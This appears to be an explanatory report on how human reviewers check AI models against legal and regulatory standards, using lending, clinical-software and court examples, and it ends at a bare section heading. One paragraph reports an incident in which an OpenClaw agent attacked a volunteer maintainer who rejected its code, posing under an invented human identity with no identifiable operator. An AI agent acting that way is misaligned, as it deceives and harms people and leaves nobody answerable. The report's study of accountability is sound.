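# Human Review of AI Models Under Law and Regulation: How to Check That a Model Meets Its Standards

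## What it means to check a model against a standard

In human review of AI models, people examine a model, its records or its outputs to decide whether it meets the rules that apply to it. Banks review the models that score loan applicants, insurers review the models that help set their prices, and judges now question lawyers and witnesses about text that a model wrote. The rules come from legislation, regulators' guidance, the terms on which technology companies sell access to their models, and courts' instructions to litigants. Reviewers' work ranges from a loan officer checking one application to a statistician spending a month examining the whole model.

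A model here is a system that turns input data into a score, a classification, a prediction or a piece of text, using a statistical method or one learned from data. Official definitions vary. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory, but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026), in a practice note on AI for people who appear before it, defines a model as the information that machine learning algorithms generate from training data and that an AI system uses to draw inferences or make decisions.

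When a model learns from data, a program adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, until the outputs closely fit past records. Nobody has to write down a reason for any weight. A lender can therefore own a model that predicts well without employing anyone who can explain why it gave an applicant a particular score.

### A loan model

Take a fictional lender that wants to predict which borrowers will default, meaning that they fail to repay. Its model uses three facts about each applicant:

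log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.03 × (debt-to-income percentage − 30) + 0.5 × missed payments − 0.1 × years in current job

The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means an even chance and a negative number means repayment is more likely. The lender refuses every application with a default probability above 20%.

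Applicant A has a debt-to-income percentage of 45, two missed payments and one year in the current job. A's log-odds of default are −2.0 + 0.45 + 1.0 − 0.1 = −0.65. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) converts log-odds L into a probability. A's default probability is about 34%, and the lender refuses the loan.

This kind of formula is a logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) counts it among the models that a person with some expertise can understand directly. *Narrative Learning is the new baseline to beat for explainable machine learning* (2025) counts a model as explainable if a person can follow written instructions and arrive at the computer's result. Anyone with a calculator can do that for Applicant A. Each part of the formula can also be understood separately. For example, each missed payment adds 0.5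 to the log-odds of default, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that has 400 inputs and several million weights. The lender could disclose every weight, and an auditor with enough time could reproduce A's score by hand. But the auditor would still not know which facts about A had mattered, because the network passes its inputs through many layers of nonlinear transformations.

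### Understanding a model, understanding an output, and testing

With the loan formula, a reader who knows how the model works also knows how it reached A's score. With an opaque model, a reader may know one without the other. Górski separates global explanations, which describe how a system works in general, from local ones, which concern a single case. A bank might truthfully announce that income carries the most weight across all its decisions, but A still wouldn't know why the bank refused A's loan. Conversely, a separate explanation method might attribute 40% of a rejection to an applicant's age of 55 (Górski's example) without explaining how the model works in general.

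Testing requires neither sort of understanding. The Federal Reserve uses the term outcomes analysis for comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. If the lender finds 1,000 past borrowers whom the model scored at about 15%, and roughly 150 of them defaulted, the model is accurate at that level, however it works internally. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes another technique that works on algorithms nobody can read. Researchers borrowed it from studies of housing discrimination, in which two testers who are alike except in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. Repeating this with many pairs reveals any pattern of unequal treatment.

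Tests miss some cases, though, including people like Applicant A. The lender never lent to A, so it will never find out whether A would have repaid. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make this point about hiring. Employers mainly observe the performance of the people they hired, so a good record among past employees does not automatically support conclusions about the applicants they turned away. Lenders likewise have the least evidence about refusals, which are the decisions people contest.

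They argue more broadly that a prediction's accuracy does not establish what the prediction means. An employer might use a model to forecast how long applicants would stay in a job. If it rejects an applicant because it takes a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence, it is making a claim about character, which the model did not measure. More data of the same kind may not help. For example, 100 recorded cases of a disease are equally consistent with 1,000 infections of which doctors detect a tenth and 200 infections of which they detect half. Choosing between the two requires another kind of evidence, or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend.

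Nor does a readable formula escape the problem. Mukundan and colleagues use a standard result about linear regression to show why. Suppose a university predicts performance from test scores (X₁) and leaves out the quality of each student's schooling (X₂), which affects performance with weight β₂. Then

weight on X₁ without schooling − weight on X₁ with schooling = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

If β₂ is 0.4 and the ratio of covariance to variance is 0.5, the weight on test scores comes out 0.2 higher than it would with schooling included, so part of what looks like the effect of ability is the effect of schooling. The exact correction is different for a logistic model, but the lender has the same difficulty. Its weight of 0.5 for a missed payment may carry some of the effect of illness or irregular wages, which it never recorded, and reading the weight does not reveal this. Such a model may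 still forecast defaults well enough, and Mukundan and colleagues do not conclude that it is useless. The lender makes a mistake when it treats the forecast as a finding about A's character.

Górski draws a related distinction between explaining a result and justifying it. A lender can tell A that two missed payments added 1.0 to the log-odds. A then knows where the number came from, but not whether the lender was entitled to refuse a loan because of it. Górski argues that the right to an explanation in EU law should be read to include that legal justification, but courts may prefer a narrower reading.

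### Four kinds of standard

A company policy binds the company's own staff, or its customers by contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November 2026, forbid customers to use the company's services for "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and the listed areas include "financial activities and credit". A lender that let an OpenAI model refuse applicants without human review would break this rule and could lose access, though it could appeal to OpenAI. The clause does not cover a three-input formula run on the lender's own computers, and it does not specify how thorough the human review must be. The lender's 20% cut-off is also a company policy, which the lender chose and can change.

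A regulatory standard is legally binding. Under Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, as reproduced on the legal website Lawplayer, a consumer can demand human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data. That includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness", covering its logic and risks. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary national laws and had to apply them from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) makes no exception for simple models, so if Applicant A lives in the EU, the lender owes A an explanation of the formula just as it would of a neural network.

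Courts publish instructions on how parties must conduct proceedings, called practice directions or, in Australia, practice notes. The Supreme Court of Victoria's note of 14 May 2026 requires people to verify AI-produced content "with meaningful human control" and to be ready to identify which parts of a document AI produced and explain how they checked them. The duty falls on the person who files the document. If A sued and the lender's solicitor used a chatbot to summarise the loan file, the solicitor would be responsible for every line of the summary.

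A validation requirement calls for an assessment of whether a model is soundly built and performs as intended. Two parts of the US banking agencies' guidance of 17 April 2026 bear directly on the loan model. The first is conceptual soundness, for which reviewers assess and document the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. Where a theoretical assessment is impractical, they may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. The second is outcomes analysis, described above. However, the agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. Such guidance usually becomes binding in practice when a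 bank writes it into its own policy.

### Who checks, and what each needs to see

| Who checks | What they have to decide | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| The user, such as a loan officer | Whether to follow the model on this application | A's data, the score, the cut-off, and the situations in which the model does badly |
| The independent validator | Whether the model is sound and fit for this use | The formula, the training data, the reasons for design choices, and actual defaults beside predicted ones |
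| The regulator | Whether the lender obeys the law across all its applicants | Results for whole groups of applicants, the lender's procedures, and the validator's findings |
| The judge | Whether a party has proved its case | Records from the time of the decision, and a witness who can explain them under questioning |
| The affected person | Whether to correct an error, contest the refusal or apply elsewhere | The main reasons in plain words, and the name of someone who can reconsider |

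A single document would not serve most of these people. A validator wants the model's weights, while Applicant A probably does not, and US law has long reflected this. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), the credit rules known as Regulation B require a lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and the official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

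Regulators are limited by staffing. The same paper describes how Colorado's insurance regulator, while drafting rules on predictive models in 2022 and 2023, oversaw hundreds of insurers with a relatively small staff and budget. It was unlikely to have the resources to judge from technical explanations whether a given practice was unfairly discriminatory. Early discussion of the rules centred on testing outcomes for racial disparities. A regulator with such limited resources learns more from a table of refusal rates than from many individual explanations.

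Judges depend on people to explain how AI was used in a case. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) expects everyone involved in a case to be able to tell the court which generative AI they used, how and for what purpose. A lawyer can put those questions to a witness, but a chatbot's answers about its own workings are not testimony.

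### Standard, evidence and the power to act

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to justify a model's use against a standard and to bear the consequences if it fails. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) starts from Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Kun finds the same arrangement in Magna Carta. In 1215 the barons of England were to elect twenty-five of their number. Any four of these could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by armed force. That force was the sanction, and Kun is blunt that there is no accountability without one.

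The loan example shows what happens when a piece is missing. Suppose a reviewer at the lender discovers that both of A's missed payments belong to another customer with a similar name. Without them, the log-odds fall to −1.65 and the default probability to about 16%, which is under the cut-off. If the reviewer has no authority to reopen the file, A is still refused. If the reviewer has full authority but the lender kept no record of the inputs, the mistake is never found. And if the lender never set a cut-off, the reviewer can't tell whether the refusal was wrong, even with the correct probability of 16%.

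Reviewers' authority is the easiest thing for organisations to leave out, because a review can look complete without it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, requires organisations that use systems it classes as high-risk to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). The US guidance similarly calls for "effective challenge" from validators, which it describes as critical analysis by experts who have enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

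Independence matters because a developer can otherwise carry out the whole check itself. *Five policy uses* draws on work by Metcalf and colleagues to describe a company that produces the information about its own system, judges that information and then decides what to do about it. The company goes through every step of accountability, but no outsider can force it to change, and it has an interest in the result.

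DLA Piper's *Explainability of AI* (2024) reports the objection that people often cannot explain their own decisions, so it is illogical to expect more of a language model. This objection has some merit when applied to explanations, but it is much weaker when applied to accountability. An employer can retrain or dismiss a loan officer who gives poor reasons, and a court can compel the officer to testify. Nobody can sue or imprison an AI system, as Nguyen and colleagues observe, so a person has to be accountable for it.

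Nguyen and colleagues analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals and found two problems that the literature they reviewed had missed: some practitioners did not know the accountability standards for their work, and there was a firm belief that certain actors are beyond sanction. They then applied their list of 20 warning signs to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and detected 17. Their evidence included an incident in which an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the maintainer had no one to take a well-documented grievance to.

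## Finding the rules that apply and turning them into checks

A reviewer starts by listing the rules that apply to the model, which the people working on it do not always know. These rules depend on what the model does, who built it, whom it affects and where those people live.

Suppose the fictional lender buys its 400-input neural network from a vendor and uses it to assess loan applicants in the EU. Its list of rules would include the AI Act, the Consumer Credit Directive, data protection law, the vendor's contract and the lender's own policies. The reviewer notes each rule's exact words, its version, the date it starts to apply and who owes the duty. For instance, the AI Act requires the vendor to explain the system to the lender, while the Directive requires the lender to explain its assessment to the applicant.

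The reviewer then rewrites each rule as a question with an observable answer, so that two people looking at the same evidence should agree. For a transparency rule, "Can a loan officer work out from the manual what a score of 0.34 means?" is a much better question than "Is the model transparent?", because someone can hand a loan officer the manual and find out. The reviewer completes the check by specifying what test to run, what evidence to keep and what counts as a pass.

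The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how to turn one rule into checks. The rule is a commitment, in a code for companies that build general-purpose AI models, about who inside the company is responsible for managing the most serious risks. The report interprets the commitment by first considering the ordinary meaning of its words, then the surrounding text and related law, then its purpose. It adds lessons from other safety-critical industries and ends with implementation priorities and a checklist. The commitment also calls for "appropriate resources", which covers staff, money, computing power and access to information. A reviewer can at least ask whether the company has each of these.

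### Matching the evidence to the rule

Some rules require that particular people can understand something. The best evidence is a test of whether those people understand it. A manual is weaker evidence because it shows only that somebody wrote an explanation. Other rules set a level of performance, such as a maximum gap between predicted and actual defaults, and the reviewer needs a measurement on a defined set of cases. A third group requires somebody to carry out a procedure, such as registering a system or keeping a log, and a dated record is usually enough evidence that they did.

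A vendor's accuracy figure does not help a loan officer understand what a score means, so it does not answer a question about understanding. OpenAI's human-review rule is procedural, so a log of reviews arguably satisfies its wording even if each review took four seconds. A lender that wants thorough reviews has to write a separate check for thoroughness.

### Which systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

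Most of the AI Act's detailed duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) describe two routes into that class. The first covers AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that already need a third-party assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Point 5(b) of Annex III names systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score.

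A reviewer can place the lender's network with four questions, using the answers that the European Commission gives in the draft:

1. Is it an AI system? The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. A neural network does. The lender's old three-input formula is a harder case, and the Commission has separate guidelines on the definition.
2. Does its intended purpose include a use in Annex III? The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents decide this. Consumer loans and mortgages count. Loans to companies do not, and neither do systems that only set prices or that serve only holiday loans, which the draft treats as non-essential.
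3. Does an exemption apply? The Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past human decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Sorting forms by type could qualify. Scoring applicants could not, because a score evaluates the case.
4. Does it profile people? A system that uses personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation or reliability cannot have an exemption. The lender's network does this to every applicant, so it is high-risk.

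Having a loan officer make the final decision does not change the answer, because human involvement, according to the European Commission, "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". It does not alter what the system is for. It can matter at the third question, as evidence that the system does only preparatory work, but a provider cannot make a system low-risk just by requiring that a human take part. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk.

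The provider classifies its own system, and if it claims an exemption, the reviewer can easily check whether it followed the required procedure. Before selling the system, the provider must write down the system's intended purpose, why it would normally be high-risk, which exemption applies and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, where the lender can look it up. National market surveillance authorities can overrule the provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

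General-purpose systems are harder to classify because their makers advertise them for almost anything. In the draft, the European Commission considers everything the provider publishes. A system counts as high-risk if those materials present it as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service will not help a provider whose advertising promotes such uses. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems and warns that it may be hard to overcome. OpenAI's clause on credit does not exclude high-stakes credit decisions, because it permits them if a human reviews them.

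The lender can also become a provider. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use. A lender that used a general office chatbot to score applicants could therefore owe every duty it had expected the vendor to perform.

The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects authorities to start from the Commission's reading (*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, 2026), so a company that departs from it should record its reasons. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's online summary, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy reported that the Commission planned to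 adopt the final text by the end of the year, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

Reviewers need guidance on meeting the high-risk requirements as well as on classification. In May the European Commission said its guidelines on meeting them were still to come. Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications written by European standards bodies, could also help. A provider that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching requirement. A reviewer should check the Journal for a relevant standard before setting their own pass mark.

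### What Article 13 requires, and from when

Article 13 sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must tell its deployers, the organisations that use the system. The system's operation must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The instructions for use must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear" (RGPD, *Article 13*, second paragraph), and deployers must be able to understand them.

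The third paragraph sets out what the instructions must contain. BAUER GROUP's *Transparency for Deployers*, one company's summary of the duty, includes:

- the provider's contact details and the system's intended purpose
- its capabilities and limitations, with accuracy figures
- known risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
- specifications for the input data
- measures for human oversight
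- the system's expected lifetime and maintenance
- information that explains the output, where relevant

Most of these are easy to check, at least for presence. The last is less strict, because "where relevant" lets a provider argue that its network cannot produce explanations and so it has nothing to describe. The general duty in the first paragraph still applies to that provider. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explanation techniques to both requirements, so the same evidence may serve for both checks. However, a provider that can generate explanations must still show that deployers understand the output.

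Article 13 is not yet in force for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. A lender that checks its network against Article 13 in December 2026 is therefore preparing for a future obligation, but it has no such delay under the Consumer Credit Directive.

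The European Commission notes in the draft that the Act applies to high-risk systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original application date, but it predates the final amendment, so a lender hoping to rely on this rule would need to check the amended Article 111 first.

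### The US rule for clinical software

US law on medical software gives human review a different role. In 2016 Congress removed some of the software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), the current guidance from FDA, the US drug and device regulator, explains the four criteria that software must meet to be excluded. Three of them require that the software not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, that it work from medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines, and that it support or advise a health professional. Software that advises patients remains a device.

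The fourth criterion requires the software's purpose to include enabling the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that misses any of the four criteria is still legal to sell, but it is subject to the FDA's rules for devices, which may require clearance before sale.

So a vendor in the US can sometimes avoid regulation by making its software easier to check, whereas the EU's classification rules don't allow this. Having a doctor present is not enough to avoid regulation in the US either. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing data. It accepts other approaches that achieve the same result. In the FDA's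 view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its suggestions and people under time pressure rely more on automated suggestions.

The guidance classifies two nearly identical programs differently. One ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks depression treatments, and both use a database of clinical studies and the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer program gives the clinician the full study reports and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. A reviewer can therefore check whether the clinician can open the studies and whether the software shows which ones fit the patient.

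A third program recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarizes its performance, but clinicians cannot see which inputs it considered, how the developer separated the training data from the validation data, or which variables drove the recommendation. The program fails the criterion because clinicians cannot understand the basis for its recommendation, and a larger training set would not change that.

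The criterion concerns only what the software enables clinicians to do, so it does not measure whether busy clinicians actually do it.

### Three clauses as checks

The table turns three clauses into checks. The third comes from a policy the fictional lender might adopt, which forbids staff to refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode or a proxy (another fact that stands in for it). The numbers are illustrative, and neither the AI Act nor the FDA prescribes them.

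| Clause | Test | Evidence to keep | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1): deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Twenty loan officers read the instructions, then answer ten questions about sample scores, including cases where the model is unreliable | The instructions, the questions and every answer | At least 18 officers get nine or more right |
| FDA criterion: clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation | Five clinicians each examine ten recommendations without the vendor's help, looking for the inputs, the supporting studies and any missing data | The labelling, screenshots and a record of each attempt | The labelling and output cover all four recommended kinds of information, and clinicians find everything in at least 45 of 50 attempts |
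| Lender's policy: no refusal because of postcode or a proxy | Look for postcode among the inputs, measure how closely each input follows postcode, then re-score refused applicants with the proxies neutralised | The input list, the calculation and both sets of scores | Postcode is absent and no refusal changes |

Twenty officers is a small sample, so the lender should know how often the first check would mislead it. If 95% of all its officers could reach nine out of ten, a random group of twenty would pass about 92% of the time. If only 75% could, the group would pass about 9% of the time. These figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of successes in twenty independent tries. If a 9% risk is too high, the lender can test more officers.

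The postcode check needs a definition of "proxy" before it can start. One option is to measure how much of an input's variation lies between postcode areas:

share between areas = variance of the area averages ÷ total variance

Each area counts in proportion to its number of applicants. Suppose the network uses the distance from the applicant's home to the nearest branch. If the total variance of that distance is 50 and the variance of its area averages is 40, its share is 80%. If the figures for income are 100 and 12, its share is 12%. A lender with a 50% threshold would treat distance as a proxy and income as an ordinary input.

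The reviewer then gives every refused applicant the average distance, runs the network again and counts the people whose default probability falls to 20% or less. If 60 of 2,000 refusals turn into approvals, those 60 applicants were refused because of the proxy, and the network fails the check.

The result depends mostly on the threshold. At 10%, income would also count as a proxy, and the lender could hardly lend at all without breaking its own policy. Someone with authority over lending has to choose the threshold, because statistics can't determine how strong a link to postcode is acceptable. The test also checks inputs one at a time. Forty inputs that are each only weakly linked to postcode might identify a neighbourhood when combined, so a careful reviewer would also try to predict postcode from all 400 inputs together.

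This check enforces the lender's promise and goes further than the EU's classification rules. The European Commission's draft guidelines list place of residence among the data that a creditworthiness evaluation may be based on, though discrimination law may still restrict the use of residence.

### Vague words and the case for them

Article 13 requires transparency that is "sufficient" and of an "appropriate type and degree". Two honest reviewers could read the same manual and reach opposite verdicts, and the wording alone would not show which was wrong. A vendor can choose the lenient reading, and a regulator that disagrees then has to defend a threshold that nobody announced.

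A closer reading removes some of the vagueness. The Article ties "sufficiently" to whether deployers can interpret the output, so the first check in the table tests loan officers instead of counting pages. It ties the "appropriate" degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers elsewhere in the Act. A reviewer can list the lender's duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system, and check whether the manual gives staff enough information to perform each one. But the Article sets no standard for how many officers must understand the output, or how well.

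The FDA's exclusion of time-critical decisions has the same problem. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency has not defined when a decision is time-critical. The FDA's examples help a little. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, or software that estimates mortality 90 days after a lung transplant. It does intend to enforce them if the cardiovascular software predicts an event within 24 hours. A developer whose software forecasts seven days ahead has to guess whether that counts as time-critical.

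Precise rules have drawbacks too. For example, the FDA's 2022 guidance, as Covington describes it, required software to offer a list of options to stay outside device regulation. Anyone can check that by counting the options on a screen. But sometimes a patient has only one suitable treatment, and developers still seemed to need a list. In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would not enforce device rules where only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. This makes more medical sense but is harder to check, because the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate."

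The case for open wording is even stronger in the AI Act, because Article 13 covers border control and exam marking as well as credit. A loan officer with an hour for each file and a border guard with a queue need different information, and one numerical threshold would probably suit neither. Providers also have an incentive to design around fixed thresholds. The European Commission's draft guards against a similar tactic. It treats several modules as a single system when their joint output influences a decision, so that a vendor cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting its product into harmless-looking parts.

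These reasons justify open-ended wording in legislation, but the reviewer still needs a pass mark. The organisation should set one in writing before anyone runs the test, explain the choice, and record that the number is its own interpretation of the law. Neither the vendor nor the team that built the model should choose it. The record should include a date for reconsidering the number, because the Commission's final guidance or a new standard could make a pass mark of 18 out of 20 too lenient.

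## Choosing an understandable model or an added explanation

Article 13 of the AI Act and the FDA's criterion for clinical software both depend on people being able to understand an output. A lender can arrange this by using an understandable model, whose path from inputs to output a competent person can follow directly, or by adding an after-the-fact explanation of the output to an opaque model. The explanation comes from a separate method or, with a language model, from the model itself.

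A reviewer can check an understandable model by reading it. With an after-the-fact explanation, the reviewer also has to check whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the output. An unfaithful explanation can still sound reasonable.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two examples from criminal justice. One is a rule list, which an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if they are:

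- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences
- of any age, with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and that is the whole model.

The other example is a scorecard, which adds up small whole numbers. For instance, people get one point for having at least two prior arrests and another for leaving prison between the ages of 18 and 24, and they lose a point if they are 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73.1%. An algorithm chose the items and the points.

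An additive model is slightly more flexible. It replaces each weight in a formula like the lender's with a curve:

log-odds of default = constant + f₁(debt) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(years in job)

The curve for years in the job might fall steeply over the first three years and then flatten, which a single weight cannot represent. The lender can print each curve and read it separately, because the effect of one input does not depend on the others.

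These models are readable only if they are short. A rule list with 200 conditions is hardly better than a neural network for someone with an hour to review it. CORELS therefore searches for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, although CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

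### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a popular family of explanation methods, uses them to divide a model's output among its inputs. The calculation starts from a reference applicant and replaces the reference values with the real applicant's values, one input at a time. An input's contribution is the resulting change in the output, averaged over every order in which the replacements could happen:

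φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs and φᵢ is the contribution of input i. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values.

A reference applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 30%, no missed payments and five years in the job. The lender's formula gives this person log-odds of −2.5, a default probability of about 8%. Applicant A's log-odds are −0.65, which leaves a difference of 1.85 to divide among the inputs.

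| Input | Reference | Applicant A | Contribution to log-odds | Contribution to probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 2 | +1.00 | +14.4 points |
| Debt-to-income percentage | 30 | 45 | +0.45 | +6.5 points |
| Years in job | 5 | 1 | +0.40 | +5.8 points |
| Total | | | +1.85 | +26.7 points |

The log-odds column needs no averaging because the formula adds its terms, so each contribution is the same in any order. The missed payments contribute the most, and without them A would get the loan, at about 16%.

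Order does matter for the probability column. Missed payments raise the probability by 10.7 percentage points if they are added first and 18.2 if they are added last, and the formula averages over all the orders to get 14.4. With three inputs there are only eight sets to try. The lender's network has 400 inputs and more than 10¹²⁰ sets, so software for such models can't try them all and usually estimates the average from a sample.

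The choice of reference applicant can change the explanation completely. Suppose the lender compares A with a typical refused applicant, who has a debt-to-income percentage of 50, two missed payments and two years in the job. Missed payments now contribute nothing, because both people have two. Debt contributes −0.15 and job tenure +0.10. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation no longer shows that the lender refused A because of the missed payments.

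### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

LIME explains one output by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour nearby. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the goal as choosing the simple model g that minimises

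Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, x′ is an altered copy, π is its closeness to the original and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that g uses.

If LIME used only copies very close to Applicant A, it would estimate that each missed payment adds about 11 percentage points to the default probability. A reader might then subtract two missed payments and expect a probability of about 12%. The lender's formula gives 16%, because the true relationship is a curve and LIME has fitted a straight line to one part of it.

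A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The lender's cut-off of 20% corresponds to log-odds of about −1.39, so A's log-odds would have to fall by about 0.74. Any of these changes would be enough:

- no missed payments (probability 16.1%)
- a debt-to-income percentage of 20 (19.8%)
- nine years in the current job (19.0%)
- one missed payment and a debt-to-income percentage of 37 (19.9%)

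Counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest change, but someone has to decide how many years in a job equal one missed payment. The lender could truthfully give A any item on the list, and each would leave A with a different idea of what went wrong.

### Does an opaque model predict better?

The lender has little reason to use an opaque model unless it is more accurate. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) states the common view that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler ones. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin argues that there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex and simpler models on properly prepared, structured data with meaningful columns.

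Rudin's best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, yet the three-rule list above has similar true and false positive rates on the Broward County data. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

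COMPAS is a weak benchmark, though. Experts designed it by hand, so beating it does not show that three rules can match the best machine learning. Rudin also reports that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending. But reoffending may be hard to predict, which would limit every method to the same low accuracy.

In Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its earlier models to find errors in the data and then correcting them, so readability made the final model more accurate. A team that receives a finished dataset and never revisits it would not get this benefit.

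*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) includes a smaller comparison on a diabetes dataset. A linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, performed comparably and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Bordt and colleagues still warn that insisting on simple models may impede innovation. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages on images, and that readable models take more skill and effort to build. This evidence is too old to settle how a scorecard would compare with a network sold in 2026.

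The lender can find out by running both models on the same past loans. Suppose it tests them on 5,000 loans and the models disagree about 300. The network is right on 165 of those and the scorecard on 135, so the network makes 30 fewer mistakes, an advantage of 0.6 percentage points. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about 9% of the time. If an average mistake costs €2,000, the advantage is worth €60,000, which the lender can compare with the cost of explaining and reviewing the network.

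Rudin makes two proposals that would make such comparisons compulsory. The weaker one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The stronger one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker rule seems easier to defend because it would give a regulator the evidence without requiring it to decide in advance which model should be used. But a vendor selling an opaque model has little incentive to build a good scorecard for the comparison, so someone else should build it.

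### When explanation methods disagree

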